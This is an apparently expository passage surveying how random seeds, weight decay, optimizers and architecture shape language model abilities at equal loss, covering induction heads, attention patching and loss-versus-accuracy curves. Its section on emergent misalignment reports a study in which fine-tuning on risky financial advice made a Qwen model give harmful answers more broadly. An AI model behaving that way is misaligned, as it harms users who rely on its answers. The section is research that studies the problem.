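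A single peak does not prove that training loss and MMLU results are unrelated, because the weaker runs could all lie slightly to one side of it. But a developer who saw only one run's training loss could not tell that the runs had split into clusters, or which cluster that run belonged to.

### Two rules for forming a question

The grammar experiment tests which of two rules a model has learned for turning English statements into questions. The hierarchical rule, which is correct, moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, while the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing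 does move?"

All the questions in the training data fit both rules, and the out-of-distribution test uses only sentences for which the rules give different results. A model scores 100% on that test if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear rule. R. Thomas McCoy and Tal Linzen were among the linguists who designed the task, and they later fine-tuned the 100 copies of BERT.

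*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained models from 50 random seeds on each of several versions of the data. Besides forming questions, the models had to copy some statements unchanged. Those statements could contain a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". This structure, called center embedding, forces a model to keep track of which verb goes with which subject. All 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule when no copied statement had a center-embedded clause, but most learned it when every copied statement had one. Every run on every version of the data scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

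When 10% of the copied statements had the simpler structure, the stable runs' accuracy on the hard questions clustered near 0% and 100%. In the other runs, this accuracy never settled, swinging up and down while loss and ordinary accuracy stayed steady. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by testing each run every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the changes. The two clusters were clear only after they left out the unstable runs. An unstable run's result depends on the checkpoint as well as the seed, unlike in Yang and Park's models, where most poor runs stayed poor.

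The variety of the data also mattered. With fewer than 5 sentence structures among the copied statements, the models memorized those structures instead of learning a general rule. With 5 to 20, many runs were unstable. With at least 50, and center embedding throughout, the runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. Better data can therefore largely remove the influence of the seed. Ginjala and colleagues similarly found that the seed mattered less in speech recognition when the training recordings were more varied.

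Zhao and colleagues repeated the question task with 80 seeds per setting and trained for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues. When the share of copied statements that favour the hierarchical rule reached 10%, mean accuracy on the hard questions rose from near 0% to about 80%. Hardly any run scored near the mean, however, because runs scored either 0%, by following the linear rule, or 80% to 100%. Even when all the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, some runs still learned the linear one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that those statements were not varied enough.

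When 90% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, larger models did better on the whole but, unexpectedly, also varied more between runs. Three-layer models' scores on the hard questions formed a single cluster around 70%, and few reached 100%, apparently because these models lacked the capacity to apply either rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%, far below a typical three-layer run.

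### How far the splits extend

Most of these experiments use tiny models and artificial tasks, and Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which seeds or sudden jumps were already known to matter. The results show that runs of one recipe can divide into those that have an ability and those that lack it, but they do not show how many abilities vary this way. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, suggests that large differences are uncommon. It compares three seeds in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and experimental configuration, on a learning scale from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and the gap was below 0.16 in nine out of ten combinations. If half the runs succeeded and half failed, a group of three would contain both kinds 75% of the time, so such half-and-half splits must be rare in this study.

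The Qwen experiment uses a realistic model, but its runs are not independent pretraining runs. They share everything the model had learned below its last attention layer, which removes one source of variation. They also retrain a scrambled top layer on much less text than the original pretraining used, which may add variation that could disappear over a full run. Repeating the pretraining could therefore produce a wider or narrower split.

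Whether runs split also depends on model size and data, because the probability of success must be well away from both 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues looked for a split in Qwen at the point where they expected the ability to emerge. A developer working far above that point might never see a failure. On addition, however, runs kept failing from the smallest size that could succeed up to the largest the researchers trained.

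Larger models often behave more consistently. On the counting task, the failing runs disappeared as model size increased, and no 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen run fell below chance. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) also found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds become more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. The grammar models are the exception, since extra layers let each run apply one rule consistently but did not ensure that it was the right one. Runs of larger models may also differ on harder abilities that small models cannot learn with any seed, but none of these experiments tested that.

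*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) reports one check on models that went through ordinary pretraining from scratch. It tested whether the PolyPythias models, which have ten seeds per size, could complete a repeated string of numbers. Models of the same size had similar training losses, but some learned to do this and others never did. Larger models were more likely to learn it and learned it earlier. In one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training and then quickly rose to about 0.6, which the researchers trace to newly learned attention patterns. That probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the probability of success, with a margin of about 30 percentage points either way when half the runs succeed.

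## What differs inside the runs

Some PolyPythias runs learn to continue a repeated string of numbers, while others with similar losses never do. To find out how such runs differ, researchers have mostly studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They can explain fairly well what changes inside a run when an ability appears, but not why it appears in only some runs.

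### Attention heads and attention patterns

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. Most of a layer works on one token at a time, but attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. At each position, a head gives every token up to that point a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The full table of weights for a prompt is the head's attention pattern. The head then computes

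output = S × V

where S is the attention pattern and V holds the information available from each token. S determines which tokens the information comes from, and V determines what that information is.

Two attention heads can work together to continue a repeated string. In the prompt "7 2 9 4 7 2 9", for example, the next number should be 4. In an early layer, a previous-token head gives nearly all its weight to the token just before the current one, so the 4 carries a record that it came after a 9. In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, starts from the final 9, uses that record to give most of its weight to the 4, and copies it.

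### Moving attention patterns between checkpoints

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined when this ability appears in the PolyPythias runs, which retrain the Pythia models with different random seeds. They counted a run as successful if the model's most likely next token was correct at the end of training. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, though at different points in training. The runs that failed were all of smaller models.

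For each successful run, they found the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and compared it with the checkpoint before it, usually 1,000 steps earlier. The probability of the right answer jumped between the two. They then used a technique called patching to test whether new attention patterns had caused the jump:

1. Give the prompt to the later checkpoint and record every head's attention pattern.
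2. Give the same prompt to the earlier checkpoint, but replace one head's pattern S with the recorded pattern S′. The head now computes S′ × V, and everything else about the model stays as it was.
3. Measure how much the probability of the right answer changes.
4. Repeat this for every head and select the 16 with the largest effect.
5. Insert the patterns of several selected heads at once.

Before selecting the 16 heads, the researchers excluded those whose attention weight on the first token of the prompt had grown at every position. Many heads put their weight on that token when no other token has useful information, and such patterns are hard to interpret.

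The earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability when all 16 patterns were in place and less when there were fewer, so no single head was responsible. The 16 heads are about 4% of the 384 in the largest of these models. Two of the 16 had changed from nearly uniform weights to the previous-token and copying patterns needed to continue a string.

Patching gives causal evidence, because the researchers changed only the attention patterns and the ability appeared. The earlier checkpoint must already have had most of what it needed apart from those patterns. However, the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt used for the final test, which probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is. Copying is also an especially favourable case, because an inserted pattern can point straight to the answer in the prompt, leaving the model little else to do. Changing the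 patterns alone might help much less in a task such as multiplication, where the answer is not in the prompt.

Both checkpoints also come from the same run, so the test shows what that run lacked just before the jump, but not why another seed learned the same patterns earlier or never learned them.

Baherwani and colleagues found similar jumps on three other tasks, and patching again produced much of the ability:

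| Task | What the model has to do | When the ability appears |
|---|---|---|
| In-context repetition | Complete a word that appeared earlier, such as "atten-" with "tion" | Early, even in small models |
| Pattern completion | Give the next number in a numbered list | Earlier in larger models |
| Indirect object identification | Complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" | Often never in models of about 124 million parameters |

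On the last task, one of the selected heads already had a pattern before the jump, but it was partly wrong because the head gave considerable weight to "John". After the jump, most of that weight moved to "Mary".

These results rest on a single prompt per task. The researchers used only one because a run can acquire an ability at different times for different prompts, so using several would blur the jump. When they tried several strings on the 410-million-parameter models, only seven of the ten runs could continue all of them. The perfect success rate at that size therefore applies to the main prompt, not to repetition in general.

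In those seven runs, different strings relied partly on the same heads. On average, two strings shared about 6 of their 16 selected heads, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. The overlap ranged from 10 heads in one run to 2 in another. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that a model may learn how to copy all at once but learn at different times which prompts call for copying.

### Why some patterns take so long to learn

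Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks where the correct pattern is known. In the first task, a model reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the original bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model has to learn which three bits determine each new bit.

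The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, each time because the model had learned one more output bit. At one of these drops, two attention heads together went from weighting all inputs nearly equally to focusing on the relevant ones. Runs on the same task with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

The rule helps explain why progress was so abrupt. If a model uses only two of the three relevant bits, its prediction is no better than a coin toss, so a partly correct pattern brings hardly any reward. The number of possible patterns also matters. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 to choose 8 out of 16, and about 601 million to choose 16 out of 32. Learning was hardest when about half the bits were relevant. With 32 bits, the models almost always failed to learn the rule within 10,000 steps unless each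 output depended on just one bit or on all of them.

The researchers then raised the heads' weights on the relevant bits throughout training. When 8 of 16 bits were relevant, an ordinary model had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, but a model given this help learned the task in under 1,000. The slow part was therefore finding the pattern, not working out the answer from the relevant bits.

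The second task had a simpler pattern. The models read rows of coloured cells, where each new cell's colour depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. Longer rows made the pattern harder to find, and with 512 cells per row the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers again raised the weights on the relevant cells, learning began after about 100 steps, however long the rows were.

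Models with more heads generally learned both tasks better, as long as each head was large enough. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head in effect searches for the pattern independently, so having more heads raises the chance that one finds it. If each head finds a pattern with probability q, the chance that at least one of H heads does so is

1 − (1 − q)^H

The 14-million-parameter Pythia model has 24 heads and the 410-million-parameter model has 384. If q were 0.2%, a made-up value, the chance would be 5% for the smaller model and 54% for the larger one. The difference in head count could help explain why success becomes more likely with size, but Pythia models of different sizes also differ in width and depth. The artificial patterns also involve fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find a different position in each text.

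Pre-pretraining, which starts training on artificial symbol sequences, also affected when abilities appeared in ordinary language models. The team trained 160-million-parameter models with four seeds. In-context repetition generally appeared earlier with pre-pretraining, but list completion did not consistently do so. Timing varies so much between seeds anyway that four are too few to measure the benefit well.

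### How seeds diverge and reconverge

Patching examines one ability at a time. To compare whole models, Fehlauer and colleagues measured how much runs with different seeds disagree about the next token. Suppose that after the same text one run gives each possible token x a probability p(x) and another gives it q(x). Their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) × log [p(x) / q(x)]

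where the sum covers all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two runs give identical probabilities and grows as they differ more. The researchers averaged it over pairs of runs and 4,662 tokens of held-out text, using five of the PolyPythias seeds at each of five model sizes. Training had four phases:

| Phase | Steps | Disagreement between seeds | State of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens get similar probabilities |
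| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Falls quickly | Predictions follow how common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Rises quickly | Models begin to use context |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 to the end | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models | Models make better use of longer context |

In the third phase, the runs became less alike even as their losses kept falling. This can happen with just two texts, each with one correct next word out of four candidates. At first, two runs give every candidate 25%, so they agree and both have a loss of 1.39 nats. Later, the first run gives the correct word 97% on the first text but still gives each candidate 25% on the second, and the other run does the reverse. Both losses have fallen to 0.71 nats, but the average KL divergence between the runs has risen from zero to about 1.65 nats.

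Runs of the smallest models disagreed about as much at the end of training as at the start. Runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" or "of", but much less on rare words and on content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives). On rare words, they disagreed more at the end of training than before it began. This fits the argument that average loss does little to constrain rare abilities, but two equally capable runs may also give a rare word different probabilities when the context leaves many words possible.

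The MultiBERTs runs, which trained BERT-type models, also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but their saved checkpoints begin too late to show the first two phases. The PolyPythias runs went through broadly similar phases on BLiMP, the test of grammatical sentence pairs.

The causes of the phases are less certain. Reconvergence begins at about the time induction heads form, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training, but the evidence is only a correlation in time. Pythia's learning rate also rises until about step 1,430 and then falls, which could affect when the runs diverge and reconverge. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to delay the induction heads or change the learning-rate schedule and see whether the phases moved.

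Runs look much more alike when compared by surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five 124-million-parameter models with different seeds and data orders, and measured their surprisals on a million tokens of unseen text. After the first 1,000 steps, the surprisals of any two runs had a correlation above 0.95. The correlation dipped and then recovered, much as in Fehlauer and colleagues' third and fourth phases.

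A high correlation can hide sizeable differences, because some tokens are easy for every run and others are hard for every run. If surprisals vary between tokens with a standard deviation of 3 bits, a correlation of 0.95 still leaves a typical difference of

3 × √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) = 0.95 bits

between two runs on the same token, which is nearly a factor of two in probability. Fehlauer and colleagues chose KL divergence partly because correlations can miss such differences.

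Chang and colleagues found strong evidence that runs learn many things on a similar schedule. They drew a curve of each token's surprisal over training and compared the curves between runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other curves. Even sudden improvements and setbacks often came at the same point in several runs. The random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found may therefore be typical of a few hard abilities rather than most of what a model learns.

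### Similar performance from different heads

Previous-token heads also appear on a regular schedule. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured how much weight attention heads give to the preceding token in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. At every size, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens. The curves for seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. The heads' position varied more. In the 14-million-parameter models, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

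This early schedule seems to conflict with the patching results. In one of the larger Pythia runs, Baherwani and colleagues found a head that began attending to the previous token in the number string only late in training, when the run became able to continue the string. The run may already have had previous-token heads for ordinary text but not yet applied the pattern to strings of numbers. That would agree with the finding that a run can learn to copy at different times for different prompts. Trott measured where the heads direct their attention in English stories and did not test what they contribute to predictions.

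Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, connected the position of attention heads to the ability to tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured how differently a model represented the shared word and checked how well this predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. Nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model improved at similar points in training, with the sharpest changes between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but their final scores varied somewhat. The head that gave the most weight to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

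Runs can therefore reach similar performance with heads in different places, so a difference in internal structure does not by itself imply a difference in ability. The example is limited, though, because the standard 14-million-parameter model explained only 15% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 52% for the 410-million-parameter model. The head may also be attending to the previous word rather than working out meanings, since the clarifying word always comes right before the ambiguous one in these sentences. When the researchers wrote "friendly sort of lamb" instead, the most attentive head in the standard model shifted its attention mainly to "of". It may be one of the previous-token heads that Trott found in the same two layers.

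Rivière and Trott disabled two of these heads in the standard 14-million-parameter model by setting the weights that produce their attention patterns to zero. Relative to its original score, the model's score fell by about 21 percentage points more than when other heads in the same layer were disabled, which shows that the two heads contribute to the result. The researchers did not disable the corresponding heads in the nine other seeds, so the evidence that heads in layer 4 do the same job there is only correlational. In the 410-million-parameter model, disabling six selected heads had very little effect, probably because other heads do overlapping work.

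In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four seeds of a two-layer model with three million parameters. The heads that handled induction also differed between runs, but the models grouped kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and repeated phrases, in similar ways.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, made the largest comparison of this kind, with 1,210 models in 26 configurations. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of each other run, then averaged the similarity across those runs. A score of 1 means every run has an essentially identical head. In an eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least consistent, especially in deeper models. The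 0.70 may overstate the agreement, because the method picks the best match and because attention weights cannot be negative, which makes even unrelated patterns look somewhat similar.

The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more consistent between runs than the heads were. That could explain how runs with different heads produce similar predictions. However, the researchers measured similarity differently for the residual stream, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

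Bali and colleagues also retrained each configuration, replacing the optimizer Adam with AdamW, a variant that slightly shrinks the weights at every step. This made the heads clearly more alike between runs in the deeper models, while perplexity on a standard text usually stayed almost the same. They did not test whether more similar heads also lead to more similar scores on specific abilities.

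## Comparisons of models matched on loss

Unlike Bali and colleagues, other researchers have directly compared the abilities of models that have nearly the same loss but differ in size, architecture, optimizer or length of training. Some found that models trained on the same data have much the same abilities whenever their losses match, while others found clear differences.

These experiments change more than the seed, but they are still evidence about the seed's effect. If even a different architecture has little effect on specific abilities at equal loss, a different seed is unlikely to have a large one.

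### Equal loss on simplified text

An early demonstration that loss can miss something came from Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models that fill in hidden words, as BERT does, on three kinds of simplified text:

- sentences from a random grammar, which builds each sentence as a tree by splitting symbols into smaller ones until only words remain
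- sequences from a hidden Markov model, which jumps at random between hidden states and produces one token from each
- text from OPT, a language model from Meta, limited to its 2,000 most frequent tokens

Because they knew how each text arose, Liu and colleagues could calculate the true probability of every hidden word. That splits the loss into two parts:

loss = entropy of the text + average KL(true, model)

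The entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, is 3.196 nats for the random grammar. The KL divergence is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. The larger models came so close to the minimum that their losses were practically equal.

In most comparisons, the researchers froze the models and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on their internal values. For the grammar, the probe predicted the symbol at a particular position in the tree. Its accuracy kept rising when pretraining continued after the loss had levelled off. Larger models also scored higher than smaller ones at the same loss, by 6.9 points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on the OPT text.

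The researchers also changed the training algorithm, adding an objective meant to spoil the probe's results without raising the loss. On the grammar, two models with 235 million parameters compared as follows:

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Task A (%) | Task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 ± 0.3 | 49.2 ± 0.8 |
| Spoiled training | 3.206 | 83.1 ± 0.6 | 42.3 ± 1.5 |
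| True probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

In the last row, the probe used the true word probabilities rather than values from a trained network. A model with perfect loss would output these probabilities, yet the probe did worse with them than with the internal values of an ordinary transformer. Perfect predictions therefore do not guarantee that a model represents the underlying structure in a form that a simple classifier can use.

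If two models both have a KL divergence of zero, they give the same probabilities for every hidden word in text from that source. They can differ only on unfamiliar text, or in how much a probe or further training can extract from them. Models of ordinary text are much further from the minimum possible loss. According to the refit of the Chinchilla data, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens is about 0.71 nats above it, so two such models can also differ in their predictions on familiar text.

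Liu and colleagues do not report repeating the pretraining, and the error margins in the table come from training the probe with five seeds. In Yang and Park's tiny models, changing only the pretraining seed could shift accuracy by far more than seven points, so a gap of that size between two single runs could in principle be due to chance. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because larger models did better on all three kinds of text.

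### Flat and sharp minima

Liu and colleagues think the better models sit in flatter parts of the loss surface. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss:

Tr(H) = Σᵢ ∂²L/∂wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the i-th weight, and each term measures how sharply the loss curves when that weight changes. Adding independent random noise with standard deviation s to each weight raises the loss by about ½ × s² × Tr(H) on average, so a small trace means a flat minimum. The trace was 8.0 for the ordinary model and 19.3 for the spoiled one, so the same noise would raise the spoiled model's loss about 2.4 times as much. The trace fell and probe accuracy rose both as training continued after the loss levelled off and as models grew.

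The argument that training prefers flat minima has three steps:

1. Even at a minimum, each batch of text pulls the weights in some direction, because no model can predict every word with certainty. Only the average pull is zero.
2. These pulls keep the weights jittering around the minimum, and the jitter raises the loss most where the surface curves sharply.
3. If many minima form a connected valley floor, the jitter slowly pushes the weights along it toward flatter places.

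For plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small random batches, the researchers prove that the weights approximately follow

dw/dt = −(1/4B) × ∇Tr(H)

along the valley floor. B is the batch size, and one unit of t takes 1/η² steps at learning rate η. Halving the learning rate therefore makes the drift four times slower, and doubling the batch size makes it twice as slow. The proof relies on a convenient fact about perfect predictors, which is that the covariance of the pulls from single examples equals the Hessian itself.

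The same reasoning could explain why larger models did better. A large network can compute any function that a smaller one can, so its flattest minimum should be at least as flat as the smaller network's.

The proof assumes a very small learning rate and a start at a perfect minimum, while the experiments used a different optimizer, AdamW. The proof also does not show that flat minima help with other tasks. Liu and colleagues prove that link only for a toy language with equal numbers of left and right brackets. A small model has to restore one hidden bracket, which it can do by counting brackets or by memorizing sequences with random features. Both solutions predict perfectly, but counting is flatter and can be reused for a new task that requires it. Given n labelled examples of the new task, a model with the flattest solution learns it perfectly with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 99.9%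 for ten examples.

The trace is also an imperfect measure, because in many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the trace without changing any output.

*Nexus* (2026) provides similar evidence from ordinary pretraining, using a more recent optimizer intended to improve results on later tasks at the same pretraining loss. At step 50,000 in a one-billion-parameter model, the curvature in the steepest direction was 1.6 with this optimizer, compared with 8.3 with AdamW. The optimizer is also designed to bring the weights closer to settings that suit individual tasks, and its developers do not yet know how much each effect contributes.

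### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tested ordinary language models with up to four billion parameters. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

new weight = weight after the usual update − η × λ × old weight

The usual strength, λ, is 0.1. Within each of five groups of models, the researchers kept the architecture, size, amount of data and other settings the same and changed only λ. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and refusing harmful requests.

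In four of the five groups, the value of λ that gave the best average result on the six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning was higher than the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss. The two values were the same in the fifth group, but that group had only three values of λ. In three groups, some models with similar pretraining losses performed differently after fine-tuning.

The clearest example is a model from the OLMo-2 family with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens:

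| Weight decay (λ) | Pretraining loss (nats) | Average accuracy before fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61 |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56 |

Before fine-tuning, accuracy on five language and common-sense tests followed the loss. After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, both models with stronger weight decay outperformed the first model, and the one with λ = 0.3 did best. Pretraining loss was therefore a poor guide to how well these models could learn the reasoning tasks.

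The second model's loss is only 0.012 above the first's, not much more than the scatter between seeds that Kim and colleagues found. The third model's loss is clearly higher, yet it can be the better starting point. This is a stronger result than a difference between models at equal loss.

Han and colleagues do not report repeating any setting with a new pretraining seed. They also took the λ = 0.1 model in this comparison from an earlier project, so it may differ from the others in more than weight decay. However, they found the same pattern in nine models trained at three learning rates and three values of λ. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay gave better results after fine-tuning. If weight decay made no difference, this order would occur at all three learning rates only about once in 216 tries.

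One possible reason is close to what Liu and colleagues found on simplified text. Han and colleagues found that linear probes for the topic of a news article or the sentiment of a film review generally worked better on models trained with stronger weight decay, and that models with better probe results also tended to do better after fine-tuning. They call this a correlation because they could not change the models' internal values while keeping everything else the same.

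### One curve for many training methods

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Using over 6,000 checkpoints, they plotted each model's loss on ordinary text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. For a given set of training data, the points followed a curve of the form

L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^k + E_test

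where the two E terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach, and K and k are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the models moved to a new curve.

Changing the training data shifted the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture had little effect, even when the researchers replaced Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model. Model size, context length (how much text a model reads at once), learning rate and learning-rate schedule had almost no effect. The researchers report that runs with different seeds fell on the same curve, but they pooled the seeds and did not measure the spread between them.

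The following models have about 420 million parameters and read about eight billion tokens each. The last three columns give their losses on the correct answers:

| Training text | Model | Loss on similar text | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.23 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
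| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 2.75 | 3.26 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.17 | 2.94 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 2.95 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

Llama and Mamba models have nearly identical loss on HellaSwag. On MMLU, changing the training text shifts the loss by up to about three nats, while changing the architecture shifts it by at most 0.3. The architectures did differ on ARC-Easy. When both were trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss was 0.46 lower than Llama's, and in a slightly smaller pair it was 0.36 lower. The similar gaps suggest that the difference is not just chance, but four models are too few to be sure.

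The outcome measured was also a loss rather than an ability. Mamba never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, yet its loss on the answers still followed the curve, so a smooth curve can describe models that can't do the task. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention one likely exception to their rule, a method that builds a deep model gradually by copying layers from a smaller one. An earlier study found that this method changes how well a model answers questions at a given perplexity.

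Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) measured accuracy as well as loss in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on parts of a single corpus. Some models trained on each document once, others trained on the same documents up to 64 times, and a third set also trained on paraphrases that another language model had written as questions, tables or lists of frequently asked questions. They kept the architecture the same and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the lowest validation loss.

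When researchers plotted average accuracy on five tests against validation loss, models of every size and training method fell on a single curve. The same was true of each test separately. The tests included HellaSwag, LAMBADA and SQuAD, which consists of questions about a passage. On harder tests, such as school mathematics and programming, the models scored close to chance, so the researchers measured loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy.

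This usefully extends the earlier result because paraphrasing changes the training text itself. At least some changes to the data apparently do not change the relation between loss and accuracy, perhaps because every paraphrase came from the same documents. Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss alone is enough to judge a model's abilities, however it was trained. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, since they used a limited set of tests and reported no repeats with new seeds.

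Lourie and colleagues cite the result of Mayilvahanan and colleagues to justify their method's assumption that perplexity corresponds to capability. If that assumption holds, a design that needs less computing power to reach any given loss also needs less to reach any given level of any ability, even abilities that nobody has thought to test. This would be convenient because small models do badly on many tests, but their loss can still be measured.

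Lourie and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing two transformer designs, one with normalization layers before the main operations and one with them after. These layers keep a network's internal values in a steady range. They sampled at least 128 combinations of settings for each design at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. On the few simple tests that such small models can partly do, including ARC-Easy, accuracy followed the same trend for both designs. The check can't cover abilities that appear only in larger models, which are the ones a developer would most like to predict. Lourie and colleagues also warn that the assumption fails if the training data change.

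### Emergent misalignment

A fine-tuning study of emergent misalignment found no difference at equal loss. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more broadly. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could learn a narrow behaviour equally well but behave better elsewhere. They fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same risky financial advice, using different learning rate schedules. In some schedules the rate fell steadily, and in others it rose and fell in cycles. Language models then scored the answers to other questions from 0 to 100 for how aligned with human values and how harmless they were.

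The researchers looked for pairs in which one run had a lower training loss than another and still got a higher score. The largest such gaps, in points, were:

| Test questions | Number | Aligned | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Questions about harm | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
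| Questions about harm | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

On 24 questions, some runs seemed much better behaved than others at a similar loss, but the gap fell from 14.4 points to 1.5 when the number of questions rose to 320. If the gap came entirely from noise that is independent between questions, it would have shrunk to about 4 points, so there is no sign of a lasting difference. On the same 320 questions, training loss and the "aligned" score had a correlation of 0.84, meaning that runs that had learned the bad advice better tended to behave worse elsewhere.

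The result applies to loss on the financial advice, not pretraining loss. The scores are averages, so they could hide opposite changes on individual questions. Zhang and colleagues do not report repeating a schedule with a new seed. They also point out that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum, or in different minima that all cause misalignment.

The hundred copies of BERT behaved differently because their training task was underspecified. The financial advice seems to have had a similar effect on every run, so a new schedule could do little to change the outcome.

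In fine-tuning, loss is sometimes a poor guide to which model is best. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models within groups that shared a starting model, dataset and training recipe. Models with lower validation loss tended to give answers that were judged better, but the rank correlation between loss and answer quality ranged from −0.88 to only −0.38.

### How far the results conflict

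Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers changed and measured:

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | New pretraining seeds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Training length, size or algorithm | Source of text | None reported | Single tasks, after a probe or fine-tuning |
| Han and colleagues | Weight decay | Architecture, size and data | None reported | Averages and single tasks, after fine-tuning |
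| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Architecture, size, tokenizer, settings | Training data | Several, pooled | Loss on correct answers, mostly averaged |
| Qin and colleagues | Size, repetition, paraphrasing | Source corpus and architecture | None reported | Accuracy and loss, averages and single tests |
| Lourie and colleagues | Design, size and settings | Training data | None | Accuracy on a few simple tests |
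| Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tuning schedule | Starting model and fine-tuning data | Not applicable | Average behaviour scores |

The two studies that found differences either trained the models further before testing them or trained a probe on their activations. The three pretraining studies that found a common curve tested models as they were. These results are compatible if loss mainly reflects what a model can already do, while its internal organisation affects what it can learn next. The OLMo-2 models trained on 210 billion tokens fit this explanation, because their scores followed the loss before fine-tuning but not afterward.

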